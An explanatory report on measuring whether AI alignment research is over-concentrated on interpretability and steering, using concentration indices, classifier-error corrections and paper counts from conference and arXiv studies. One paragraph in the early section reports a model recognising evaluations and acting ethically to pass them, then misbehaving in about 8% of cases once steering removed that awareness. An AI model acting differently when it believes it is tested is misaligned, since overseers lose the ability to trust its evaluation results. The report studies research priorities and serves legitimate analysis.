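# Measuring topic crowding in alignment research through publication and community data

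## What is topic crowding in alignment research?

Topic crowding occurs when so much of a research field's effort goes into one topic that one more researcher would add less there than elsewhere. In AI alignment research, complaints about crowding usually concern two related topics, interpretability and steering, which some people in the field think draw too many researchers while other problems get too few. Counting papers or people can test the claims about numbers in these complaints, but the claims about value and motive need other evidence.

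### The field and the topics in dispute

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. It is part of AI safety research, which also covers testing for dangerous capabilities, defending models against attack and keeping control of a system that misbehaves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, shows how broad the wider field is, with chapters ranging from risk assessment, including the risk of losing control, to specifying, building and verifying trustworthy systems.

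Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings. A language model is a neural network that turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer until it can predict the next word. Mechanistic interpretability, a part of this research, tries to identify the specific computations inside the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the area, requires mechanistic work to study the model's internals and to intervene on them, so that its claims are about causes and not only correlations.

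The sparse autoencoder is a widely used tool for addressing the problem that a single neuron in these networks often responds to several unrelated concepts. It is a small second network trained to convert the activations at one place in the model into a much longer list, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuild the original activations from that list. Training penalises inaccurate rebuilding and the use of many entries at once. The entries, known as features, often match a pattern that a person can name.

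Steering changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activations as it runs, without retraining it. Researchers usually run the model on examples of two contrasting behaviours, average the activations for each, and subtract the second average from the first to get a direction, v. They then replace the model's activations h with h + αv during a run, where α sets the strength and a negative α pushes the model away from the first behaviour.

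Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 essay by the company's mechanistic interpretability team, describes a small example. While testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, Anthropic found that the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests had dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic's researchers built a steering vector for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it, the model misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases. The DeepMind team cautions that it is hard to verify whether steering reveals what the model would otherwise do or produces the behaviour as a side effect.

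These topics aren't clearly separated. *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, a page of an online review of the field, lists 44 papers under sparse coding, which includes sparse autoencoders, and 15 under activation engineering, another name for steering. But its definition of "pragmatic interpretability" also mentions steering, and the compilers admit that the whole section "isn't very conceptually clean". Any count therefore depends on its taxonomy, the list of categories used to sort the papers.

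### Four claims that people run together

Someone who says that everybody is doing interpretability may just mean that the topic is popular, in the sense of having many researchers or papers, and it is. Introducing a 2025 interview with the DeepMind researcher Neel Nanda, Robert Wiblin says mechanistic interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) reports 100 papers on the topic in 2025 across three publication venues, after 3.7-fold growth.

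Concentration is how unevenly effort is spread across the field's topics. One measure of it is the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared topic shares. A topic's paper count can rise while its share falls, if the rest of the field grows faster. In *Whose Safety?* (2026), for example, research on interpreting and understanding models made up 55.9% of the safety papers from 2020 but only 32.5% of those published five years later. The two studies' figures therefore do not conflict, though they cannot be combined because the studies use different categories.

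Crowding is a claim about the value of the next researcher. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, show with a simple case how it can arise. Two researchers face two problems, worth H and L, with H the larger. One researcher alone solves a problem with probability p. Two on the same problem solve it with probability q, which is more than p but less than 2p, because their efforts overlap. Putting both on the better problem is best overall only if

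(q − p)H ≥ pL,

that is, if the second person's extra contribution there at least equals what that person would add on the other problem. But each researcher expects half the reward for the shared problem, so both will choose it whenever

½qH ≥ pL.

Since q is less than 2p, half of q is larger than q − p, so for a range of values of H and L both researchers choose the better problem even though they would produce more by splitting up. For example, with p = 0.5, q = 0.75, H = 10 and L = 6, they produce an expected value of 7.5 if both work on the better problem and 8 if they split up. But each prefers a half share of the better problem, worth 3.75, to working alone on the other, worth 3.

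If anything, the rival's presence makes the better problem less attractive, so neither researcher is copying the other here. The model also fixes the total number of researchers, so an excess in one area means a shortage in another. It assumes that everyone knows how valuable each problem is before choosing, which nobody in alignment does. The model does not show that concentration is always bad. Hopenhayn and Squintani note that where researchers can switch topics without any loss and do not duplicate one another's efforts, the best plan is to put everyone on the most valuable problem and then move them all to the next.

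Finally, herding concerns why people choose a topic. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, say that an investor herds when learning what others have done changes her decision. In research, a student herds if she meant to work on evaluations but switches to sparse autoencoders because her classmates chose them. If the whole class had instead read the same promising result and each student had independently chosen sparse autoencoders, that would be "spurious herding", in which similar people with similar information act alike.

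Real herding can be rational. In a model that Bikhchandani and Sharma review, people choose between two options in sequence. Each person has a private hint that is right somewhat more often than not, and sees the earlier choices but not the hints behind them. Once one option leads by two, every later person does best to follow, whatever their own hint, so their choices add no information. If each hint is right 55% of the time, the crowd settles on the wrong option with probability 0.434, only slightly less than the 0.45 for one person deciding alone. In principle, a thousand researchers could choose a topic in this way because of the judgement of the first few.

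Two hypothetical fields help show that each claim can hold without the others. In the first, a thousand researchers are spread evenly over ten topics, each person having chosen independently. Interpretability has a hundred researchers and four hundred worthwhile problems that nobody has started, while the other topics have about as many problems as people. Interpretability is therefore popular but badly understaffed. The second field has only ten researchers, seven of them on interpretability, and the supply of problems is the same. This field is concentrated, but seven people are not many, and an eighth would still be useful.

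Crowding and herding can each occur without the other, even when researchers are spread evenly across topics. Suppose thirty researchers work on ten topics, three on each, and one topic consists of a single problem that one competent person could settle. That topic is crowded, but if its three researchers have never heard of one another, they did not follow each other there. Now suppose the researchers are still evenly spread, but two of the three on one topic chose it only because they saw a friend go there. That is herding, but the topic is not crowded if it has enough work for thirty people.

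### What counting leaves open

Once researchers agree on a taxonomy, they can use counts to measure how popular each topic is and shares to measure how concentrated the field is. Neither measures the value of the next paper. After 100 papers on a topic, the next one could open up a new line of work or be one that nobody needed.

Duplicated results would be a sign of the second case. *Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* (2018) summarises earlier work on biomedicine using millions of papers and patents over 30 years. As fields grew larger and denser, scientists clustered on popular treatments and mechanisms and made publishable discoveries at a lower rate. In mature fields this led to "pathological crowding", in which people kept testing ideas that others had already found false without publishing the result. Even so, a popular drug or mechanism was more likely than a neglected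 one to prove useful in a new context.

Some repetition is useful. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which one team explained how small networks learn a class of algebraic operations, a second team argued that the explanation was incomplete, and a third showed that both accounts were incomplete. An analyst who only counted papers on the same question would have marked two of the three as redundant. There seems to be no count of duplicated results in alignment research, and a useful one would have to separate replications that change researchers' views from accidental repeats.

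Falling novelty is easier to measure at scale. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) analysed 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They measured how unequally keywords were used in each year's abstracts with the Gini coefficient, which is zero when all keywords are equally common. It rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in the eight years after 2017, which is evidence of concentration. They also treated nouns as ideas, counting a noun as new when it first appeared in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years. The share of new ideas jumped after each of two breakthroughs, in 2012 and 2017, and then declined. That decline is closer to evidence of crowding, but nouns are a crude proxy for ideas, and researchers who introduce fewer new terms may be testing existing ideas. The data also cover all of computer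 science, and alignment is only a small part of it.

Places per applicant is the number of posts or training places divided by the number of people who want them. When this ratio is low, one more applicant adds little, mostly displacing someone who would have done similar work, though one more mentor might add a great deal. A low ratio is therefore a warning to newcomers, but it may also be a reason for funders to expand the topic.

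Judging whether a topic is crowded also requires a comparison with neglected alternatives, because crowding is relative. A small share does not prove neglect, since the topic may be unpromising. Barez and colleagues recommend that anyone planning a large investment in mechanistic interpretability first estimate the marginal safety improvement against other uses of the same resource. The Google DeepMind team came closest to making such a comparison in practice, after spending much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It had expected classifiers built on them to handle unfamiliar data better, but they mostly did not. The team still found sparse autoencoders good for discovering unexpected things inside a model, but not useful enough to "justify the field's levels of investment".

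That claim of crowding comes from people who did the work, and it applies only to sparse autoencoders. The same team calls for more researchers to take up a pragmatic style of interpretability, so the claim does not extend to the whole topic. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* goes further, treating more than a decade of research as grounds for doubting mechanistic interpretability altogether.

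Identifying herding requires data from the people making the choices. Bikhchandani and Sharma warn that outcome data have little power to distinguish imitation from a shared response to public news, and that the causes of a cluster are hard to separate without data on what people privately expected. A study of alignment research would therefore need to ask researchers what they believed before they knew what their peers had picked, or at least record when each researcher chose a topic and what they could see at the time.

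### Surges from tools and surges from money

A topic can grow without imitation. In a tooling-driven surge, it grows because software, open models or data make its experiments easier to run. A student who can download a model and a set of trained sparse autoencoders may finish in a week a project that once needed a company's resources.

A funding-driven surge is growth that comes from grants, salaries or investment directed to the topic. The experiments may cost as much as before, but more people can afford to work on them.

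Either kind can look like herding on a graph, because many people move in the same direction at once. Telling them apart requires evidence about timing and about who gained access to what. Either can lead to crowding or fall well short of it.

### Five kinds of data

Researchers leave traces at several points between having an idea and publishing a result. The lags below are rough estimates based on how each process works. Nobody appears to have measured them for alignment research.

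| Data | What it records | Typical lag |
|---|---|---|
| Conference papers and preprints | Finished work | Several months from the start of a project for a preprint, often a year or more for a conference paper |
| Forum posts | Discussion, including early results | Days to weeks |
| Workshop submissions | Attempted work, including what reviewers reject | A few months |
| Applications to training programs | Career intentions | Little or none; they run months ahead of the research itself |
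| Surveys | Opinion | None on the day people answer, then months until publication |

Headcounts complement the surveys because they record who holds a job on a topic rather than what people think of it. Application data also needs careful interpretation. At MATS, which places new AI safety researchers with mentors, people apply to streams, each run by one mentor or team, so a well-known mentor may attract applicants whatever the topic.

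Analysis adds another delay. Lu and colleagues published in October 2026 using a database snapshot from December 2025, and the survey by Barez and colleagues, published in November 2026, covers methods up to mid-2026. If newcomers began to abandon interpretability tomorrow, applications and forum posts would show the change within months, but the number of published papers could keep rising for another year.

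## How can the concentration of research topics be calculated?

Every measure of concentration starts from topic shares. If nᵢ is the number of papers on topic i and N is the number in the whole field, the topic's share is

sᵢ = nᵢ / N.

The post *How much of ML research is about AI safety* introduces the AI Safety Research Tracker, a database in which a language model sorted 2,328 safety papers from three machine learning conferences into 17 topics. Interpretability is the largest topic, with 657 papers, or 28.2% of the total. The next largest are alignment training (457), adversarial robustness (298), red-teaming (286), safeguards (199) and scalable oversight, the supervision of systems whose work people cannot easily check (164). The other eleven topics have 267 papers in total.

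A topic's share of research depends on how broadly the field is defined, as well as on the topic itself. In *How we define AI safety*, the Emerging Technology Observatory, which runs a public research database, includes robustness, explainability and undesired bias, and calls measurements of safety research "inherently imprecise". *Whose Safety?* uses a much narrower definition, centred on highly capable systems. Of 1,882 papers that another study had labelled as safety, only 27.3% met its criteria. Doubling the Tracker's field by adding 2,328 papers on other subjects would reduce interpretability's share to 14.1%, even if no researchers left interpretability.

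### Four ways to summarise the shares

The post prints no concentration index, but its totals are enough to calculate the usual ones. For k topics, the formula for the Herfindahl index is

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ².

The index is the probability that two papers drawn at random, with replacement, are on the same topic. It ranges from 1/k, when all k topics are the same size, to 1, when every paper is on one topic. The Tracker's totals give 0.164, or about one chance in six.

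Squaring the shares gives large topics extra weight. Interpretability has 28% of the papers but accounts for 49% of the index, while the eleven smallest topics together have 11% of the papers and account for about 1%. Nine papers were about controlling misbehaving systems, and doubling that number would lower the index only from 0.164 to 0.163.

The effective number of topics is 1/HHI. With k equally sized topics, the index is k × (1/k)² = 1/k, so the effective number is k. For the Tracker it is 6.1, so its 17 uneven topics are as concentrated as about six equally sized ones.

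Entropy gives small topics more influence:

E = −(s₁ ln s₁ + s₂ ln s₂ + … + sₖ ln sₖ),

where ln is the natural logarithm. It is zero for a single topic and ln k for k equal topics. The Tracker's figure is 2.08, against a maximum of 2.83. Raising e to the power E turns entropy into a number of equal topics too, in this case 8.0. That is higher than 6.1 because the eleven smallest topics account for 23% of the entropy. Someone worried about one dominant topic should look at the Herfindahl index first, and someone worried that small topics are disappearing would learn more from entropy.

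The Gini coefficient compares every topic with every other:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |sᵢ − sⱼ| / 2k.

The Gini coefficient approaches 1 when one of many topics accounts for all the research. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) uses it to measure how unevenly papers in a research field fall across the topics in the OpenAlex database. For the Tracker, the coefficient is 0.65. A weakness is that it ignores how many topics there are. A field with two equal topics and a field with twenty both score zero, although the Herfindahl index is 0.5 for the first and 0.05 for the second.

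### Moving the category lines

Adversarial robustness researchers try to keep a model reliable when someone tampers with its inputs, while red-teaming researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses. An analyst could reasonably put both topics in one category. Merging two topics with shares a and b raises the Herfindahl index by 2ab, because (a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab. These two topics have shares of 0.128 and 0.123, so merging them raises the index by 2 × 0.128 × 0.123, or 0.031.

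| Measure | Original 17 topics | Adversarial robustness and red-teaming merged | Five smallest topics pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability's share | 28.2% | 28.2% | 28.2% |
| Herfindahl index | 0.164 | 0.195 | 0.164 |
| Effective number of topics | 6.1 | 5.1 | 6.1 |
| Entropy | 2.08 | 1.90 | 2.06 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.54 |

The first merger lowers the effective number of topics by one, though no research has changed. Pooling the five smallest topics, which have 27 papers in total, leaves the Herfindahl index where it was but cuts the Gini coefficient sharply because it removes several nearly empty categories.

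Splitting a category can change the results even more. Suppose that half of the 657 interpretability papers were mechanistic and the analyst gave them their own category. The Herfindahl index would fall to 0.124, the effective number of topics would rise to 8.1, and alignment training would become the largest topic.

These indices can therefore be compared only within one fixed taxonomy. The 2,182 safety papers in *Whose Safety?* have a Herfindahl index of 0.204 when sorted into 19 topics and 0.242 when sorted into seven broader groups. The difference between 0.204 and the Tracker's 0.164 doesn't show that one set of conferences is more concentrated than the other, because the two lists define topics differently. For example, *Whose Safety?* has 127 papers under adversarial robustness, and the Tracker has 298. Some analysts rescale the index to (HHI − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k), which runs from 0 to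 1 for any number of topics k. The rescaled index still depends on the taxonomy, because the merger described earlier raises it from 0.112 to 0.142.

A better remedy takes account of how similar the topics are. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, measured the diversity of AI preprints with several indices, including the Rao-Stirling index:

R = Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ.

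Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between topics i and j, estimated from how often the two occur in the same papers. If every pair of different topics is at distance 1, R is 1 − HHI. But if adversarial robustness and red-teaming are only 0.1 apart, merging them lowers R by 0.003, instead of by 0.031 as it would at distance 1, provided the merged topic is as far from the others as its parts were. There seems to be no published Rao-Stirling figure for alignment research.

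### Separating a topic's growth from the field's

A topic's paper count is the field's count multiplied by the topic's share, so its growth between two years splits in the same way:

n₂/n₁ = (N₂/N₁) × (s₂/s₁).

*Whose Safety?* counts 34 safety research papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, a 37.7-fold increase. Papers in the interpretability and understanding group grew about 22-fold, from 19 to 417, so the group's share fell to 0.58 of its starting value. The field's expansion accounts for more than all of the group's growth, since the group would have had about 716 papers in 2025 if it had kept its 2020 share.

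The field's growth can be split further into two factors. The ten conferences accepted 2.9 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020, and safety's share of those papers rose by a factor of 13. The full calculation is therefore 2.9 × 13 × 0.58, or about 22.

This calculation does not identify causes. If interpretability attracted newcomers to safety who then worked on something else, their papers would count toward the field's growth. The comparison also counts interpretability as part of the field. Without it, the number of safety papers grew from 15 to 865, a factor of about 58.

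### Correcting for misclassified papers

A classifier that reads abstracts will miss some interpretability papers and wrongly include others. Its sensitivity, α, is the fraction of true interpretability papers that it labels correctly. Its specificity, β, is the fraction of other papers that it correctly leaves out. If the true share is s, the observed share is

s* = αs + (1 − β)(1 − s),

and solving for s gives

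s = (s* + β − 1) / (α + β − 1).

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests. It can change an estimate substantially. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey in which 5.3% of 225 pregnant participants tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. With a sensitivity of 0.941 and a specificity of 0.969, the corrected prevalence is 2.4%.

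The Tracker's makers publish the classifier's reasoning for each paper but no measured error rates, so an example has to borrow them. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) tested the language model GPT-5.4 on a different yes-or-no task, judging whether pairs of peer-review comments were similar. The model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. With those rates, interpretability's observed 28.2% becomes

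(0.282 + 0.968 − 1) / (0.871 + 0.968 − 1) = 0.298.

In this example, the true number of interpretability papers is about 694. The classifier misses 89 of them and wrongly adds 52 others, which gives the observed count of 657.

The correction is also uncertain. The variance formula in Edwards and colleagues' article gives a 95% interval of roughly 25% to 34% for the true share. More than three-quarters of the variance comes from having only 164 test pairs, so labelling more examples by hand would help more than collecting more papers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes allocating the hand-labelling in a way that shortens the interval. Even that may not be enough with a poor classifier, because the correction becomes unstable when its denominator, α + β − 1, is small, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out.

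A single pair of error rates cannot be applied to every topic. A specificity of 0.968 would put about 74 papers into the control category by mistake, but that category has only nine papers in total. The specificity for control must therefore be at least about 0.996.

False positives especially distort counts of rare categories. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of police crash reports, warns that when something occurs about once in a thousand cases, false positives outnumber true cases unless specificity is nearly perfect. Safety papers were nearly that rare in 2019, when the Tracker has only nine out of 2,701 accepted papers. A classifier with 99% specificity would have added about 27 false ones. Screening in two stages can reduce this error. In *Whose Safety?*, a first pass kept 3,172 possible safety papers, and a second, more detailed pass confirmed 2,182 of them.

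If a classifier's error rates change over time, they can create a false trend. Suppose interpretability's true share stayed at 30%, but the classifier identified 70% of older interpretability papers, which used different vocabulary, and 90% of recent ones. Even with no false positives, the share would appear to rise from 21% to 27%. Edwards and colleagues allow error rates to differ between the groups being compared. Applying this to a time trend would require measuring the error rates for each period.

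*Whose Safety?* partly checked its labels by having a second language model relabel a sample of ethics and safety papers. The two models agreed on the topic group for 85% of 363 papers, but two models can make the same mistake. The human reviewer examined disagreements about other labels but not about topic groups.

### Small years, mixed topics and unequal papers

Interpretability accounted for 19 of 34 papers in 2020, or 55.9%. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion from a small sample, runs from 39% to 71%. In 2025, it accounted for 417 of 1,282 papers, and the interval runs from 30% to 35%. The share very probably fell, but the size of the drop is much less clear.

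Small samples also push the Herfindahl index upwards, because nine papers can't cover 17 topics. If safety research had always had the Tracker's overall shares, the index would average 0.257 in a year with nine papers and 0.165 in a year with 999. An unchanging field would seem to have become less concentrated. The remedy is to calculate the probability that two different papers share a topic,

Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / N(N − 1),

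which has no such bias. To put an interval around a Gini coefficient, *Whose fairness?* (2026) drew 10,000 random resamples of its papers, recalculated the coefficient for each and kept the middle 95% of the results. The same procedure works for the other indices, although it does not remove the upward bias.

Pooling several years can hide concentration. If interpretability dominates one year and red-teaming the next, the combined shares look more even than those of either year. The Tracker's pooled index of 0.164 can't be higher than the paper-weighted average of its yearly indices. For counts of papers per person, pooling can instead increase measured concentration. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a study of AI-assisted mathematics, reports a Gini coefficient of 0.449 across authors for March to August 2026 combined, higher than in any single month except May, because some authors kept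 adding papers while others appeared only once.

Some papers belong to more than one topic. For example, a paper that uses a sparse autoencoder to detect deception belongs to both interpretability and deception research. The classifier in *Whose Safety?* could record a second topic, but the topic totals use only the first. Suppose that 100 of the Tracker's 457 alignment-training papers were equally about interpretability. Splitting each of them evenly between the two topics would raise interpretability's share to 30.4%. Counting them in full under both topics would raise it to 32.5%, but the shares would then add up to more than 100% and could not be used directly in the Herfindahl formula. Klinger and colleagues calculated the Herfindahl index both from all the topics in each paper and from its main topic alone, which is a sensible check on any result.

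Finally, papers differ in how much work they represent. The Tracker's post doesn't give team sizes by topic, but suppose interpretability papers had four authors on average and other safety papers had six. Interpretability's share of authorships would then be 20.8%. With the averages reversed, it would be 37.1%. Counting authorships also counts a prolific researcher many times, so a study of people should count each person once and split that count among their topics. Even then, a full-time researcher and a student with a summer project would count equally. Weighting by effort would require data on the months of work spent on each paper, which nobody seems to have collected for alignment research.

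### Is safety research unusual?

AI research as a whole became more concentrated between about 2012 and 2021. Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, identified 150 topics from the titles and abstracts of 494,311 papers from 1990 to 2021. The Gini coefficient of the topic shares fell until about 2012 and then rose through 2021. They suggest that the growing dominance of deep learning may have caused the rise. The yearly figures are comparable because the same topics cover the whole period.

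Lu and colleagues found that keyword inequality began to rise only in 2017, with no break in 2012. But their data cover all of computer science, whereas Zhou and colleagues counted topics in selected AI conferences and journals. AI's share of computer science papers also rose from 40% to more than 55% between 2017 and 2025, so some of the later narrowing may reflect AI growing faster than other subfields rather than narrowing within AI. Klinger and colleagues, whose preprint data end in August 2020, found only that the diversity of AI research had stagnated.

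Safety research, by contrast, seems to have become less concentrated between 2020 and 2025. *Whose Safety?* doesn't give a Herfindahl index by year, but its group shares and totals are enough to calculate a range. Across its seven groups, the index was between 0.36 and 0.38 in 2020 and between 0.22 and 0.33 in 2025. The upper limit for 2025 holds because no group can have had more papers that year than in all six years combined. Correcting for the small 2020 sample of 34 papers lowers that year's index by about 0.02, which still leaves it above the 2025 range, but so few papers are weak evidence of a trend.

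The spread came largely from research on attacking and constraining language models, which was a small part of safety research in 2020. At the start, one group had more than half of the safety papers, so the field had plenty of room to spread out. Comparing an index over seven groups with one over 150 topics cannot show whether safety research is now more or less concentrated than the rest of AI research.

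## What share of published safety papers is about interpretability and steering?

About three in ten safety papers at the main AI conferences are about interpretability. The share is 28% in the AI Safety Research Tracker and 35% in *Whose Safety?*. Neither collection has a category for steering, so there is no comparable figure for it.

### What the two conference collections contain

The three machine learning conferences in the Tracker, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted 55,794 papers from 2019 to 2026, not counting NeurIPS 2026, which had yet to take place. The Tracker's language model used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It also scored each safety paper on a seven-point scale for how central safety was to the work.

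*Whose Safety?* covers the same three conferences from 2020 to 2025 and adds seven more: the general AI conference AAAI, three on language processing (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL) and three on AI ethics (FAccT, AIES and EAAMO). Of its 69,290 papers, 2,182 are about safety.

| Year | Tracker: safety papers | Share of accepted papers | *Whose Safety?*: safety papers | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
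| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | – | – |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021–2022 | 79 | 0.8% | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 1,282 | 6.4% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% | – | – |

The two collections agree closely on how much safety research there is, but they are not independent. Both teams used DeepSeek models and nearly the same four classes, and all 17 of the Tracker's topics appear among the 19 in *Whose Safety?*. They also started from almost the same papers at the three shared conferences, with both collections containing 3,669 accepted papers for 2020 and 6,619 for 2023. Any differences in the results must therefore come from the rules for sorting papers or from the seven extra conferences, not from papers that one team failed to collect.

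### More papers, smaller share

*Whose Safety?* groups 761 papers on interpretability with 18 on monitoring (watching a model for signs of misbehaviour) under the heading "interpretability and understanding". The number of papers in this group grew about 22-fold between 2020 and 2025, but its share of safety papers fell from 55.9% to 32.5% because the rest of safety research grew faster.

Most of that faster growth was in research on attacking, constraining and testing language models. Three groups covering this work grew from 18% of safety papers in 2020 (roughly six papers) to 60% in 2025 (roughly 770). Shares can be misleading without counts. For example, agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, fell from 17.6% of safety papers to 0.6%, although the number of papers rose from six to about eight.

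Although the interpretability group's share of safety papers fell, its share of all papers accepted by the ten conferences rose from 0.27% to 2.1%. An attendee's impression that interpretability has become much more common is therefore consistent with its decline within safety.

### Why the early years disagree

According to the Tracker, adversarial robustness was the largest safety topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. In *Whose Safety?*, interpretability and understanding already made up more than half of all safety papers in 2020.

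Much of the difference probably comes from how each codebook treats research on small or specialised models. *Whose Safety?* counts interpretability research as safety if it gives general insight into how models represent things or reason, even when the model is a toy. It counts adversarial robustness research as safety only when it concerns language models or agents, and puts the robustness of specialised vision models in a separate reliability class. Much of the robustness research in 2020 was about image classifiers, so the codebook excluded that work but kept interpretability research on models that were just as small or specialised.

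At most six of the 34 safety papers in 2020 were about adversarial robustness, compared with 19 in the interpretability group. Between 14 and 20 more robustness papers would have put that topic first. The reliability class contained many candidates. It included about 580 of the 1,882 papers that another study had labelled as safety, although these cover several years and not all of them concern robustness.

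The same rule may exaggerate the later fall in interpretability's share. When robustness researchers moved from attacking image classifiers to attacking chatbots, their work began to count as safety, while interpretability work had counted all along. Part of the fall could therefore come from researchers attacking different models, even if the number of people working on attacks stayed the same.

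The Tracker's post doesn't give its rule for including robustness papers, but the rule is probably looser, since the Tracker lists more than twice as many adversarial robustness papers from only three conferences. It must still leave out most robustness research from 2020, because it lists only 26 safety papers of any kind for that year.

The extra conferences may matter too. Researchers at language conferences were already probing the internals of language models in 2020, and *Whose Safety?* includes their papers, but the Tracker does not. Measuring this effect would require topic counts for each conference in each year.

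The samples are also small. The Tracker has 26 safety papers for 2020, 31 for 2021 and 48 for 2022. If ten of the 26 were about robustness and eight about interpretability, reclassifying two borderline robustness papers as interpretability would reverse the order. *Whose Safety?* marks the shares for any year with fewer than 50 safety papers as unstable.

Its 2020 figure also depends heavily on the least reliable step in the sorting. After a broad first screening, the language model classified each candidate paper by whether safety was at least a joint goal or only a side note. In every year, the candidates' share of accepted papers was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher than the final safety share. That implies roughly 140 candidates in 2020, of which only about a quarter passed, compared with about four in five in 2025. A second language model agreed with 85% of these decisions, but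 much of that agreement would be expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.46. A human reviewer agreed with the original model in 29 of 34 disputed cases, which is reassuring about the later years, when most candidates passed easily.

Both rankings for 2020 to 2022 are therefore weak evidence. The recent figures are more reliable, because three-quarters of the Tracker's safety papers date from 2025 and 2026, and interpretability is the largest topic in both collections.

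### Mechanistic interpretability on its own

Both collections put all interpretability research in one category, although complaints about crowding are often about mechanistic interpretability. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* counts it separately. The study covers 80,814 papers from 2017 to 2025 at ACL, ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and the computer vision conference CVPR. Its software picks out the phrases that best match each paper's overall content and merges spelling variants under one label. The label "mechanistic interpretability" applied to 13 papers from 2023, 27 from 2024 and 100 from 2025.

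Mechanistic interpretability papers grew 3.7-fold in 2025, which was fast but not unusual. Papers labelled "reasoning" grew 4.6-fold that year, those on language model agents 4.3-fold and those on video generation 4.2-fold. Mechanistic interpretability was still 0.5% of the papers at these conferences, up from 0.2% the year before.

The study has no category for safety as a whole, so it can't give a share of safety research, but growth rates allow a rough comparison. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of safety papers grew by a factor of 2.0 in the Tracker and 2.2 in *Whose Safety?*. If the labels are accurate, mechanistic interpretability gained share within safety that year, even though interpretability as a whole had lost share since 2020. Some of this growth may come from wider use of the term, since a researcher who reverse-engineered part of a network in 2023 might have called the work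 "interpretability" and called similar work "mechanistic interpretability" in 2025.

The study also projects 300 to 500 papers a year on the topic by 2027. The early-warning rule behind this projection has a modest record. In a test on past data, 19 of the 71 topics it flagged went on to triple. It missed the broader label "interpretability", which grew 4.4-fold from its 2022 level, because the rule is designed to flag new terms and that one was already in use.

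### Counting preprints on arXiv

Conference proceedings leave out papers that were rejected or never submitted. Many of those papers are on arXiv, the server where most machine learning researchers post preprints. But arXiv has no category for AI safety, so an analyst has to search for safety papers. The Tracker's website includes an experimental arXiv trend line, but the post that introduces it gives no figures from the line.

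*A genealogy of AI safety*, a forum post from July 2026, gives yearly paper counts. The author searched titles and abstracts for groups of synonyms, limited each search to relevant arXiv categories and sorted the results by submission date. At first the interpretability search included the word "interpretability" alone, which brought in papers from almost every part of machine learning. Dropping it cut the count severalfold. The narrower search covers mechanistic interpretability, sparse autoencoders and probing, which tests whether a simple classifier can read specific information from a model's activations. To count papers across the field, the author ran one combined search for phrases specific to safety and counted each paper once.

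| Year | Interpretability papers | Safety papers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 69 | 351 | 20% |
| 2022 | 81 | 427 | 19% |
| 2023 | 125 | 890 | 14% |
| 2024 | 257 | 2,191 | 12% |
| 2025 | 657 | 3,813 | 17% |

The ratio isn't a true share, because an interpretability paper that never uses a safety phrase adds to the first count but not the second. Its trend is still informative. The ratio had fallen by 2024 and then partly recovered, which fits the jump in mechanistic interpretability at conferences in 2025. Its overall decline since 2021 is much gentler than the one in *Whose Safety?*, whose starting year has only 34 papers. But both signs of a recovery rely on keywords, so wider use of a term could have produced both.

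#### Search terms and false matches

"Alignment" is the hardest word to search for because other fields use it too. It can mean lining up two scans in medical imaging, matching two genetic sequences in biology, or pairing words across languages in translation. Requiring a longer phrase such as "AI alignment" or "value alignment" removes most of these papers but also loses safety papers that use the word alone. *Whose Safety?* used a language model instead of keywords partly for this reason. In a keyword search, reading a random sample of the matches and another of the papers that did not match gives an estimate of how many papers were wrongly included and how many were missed.

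Widening the search terms midway can also exaggerate a topic's growth. *Genealogy* kept adding synonyms and categories, and warns that much of the apparent jump in the counts for individual topics came from these wider searches. Rerunning one fixed list of terms for every year avoids this, but the list will still favour recent papers if it uses recent vocabulary.

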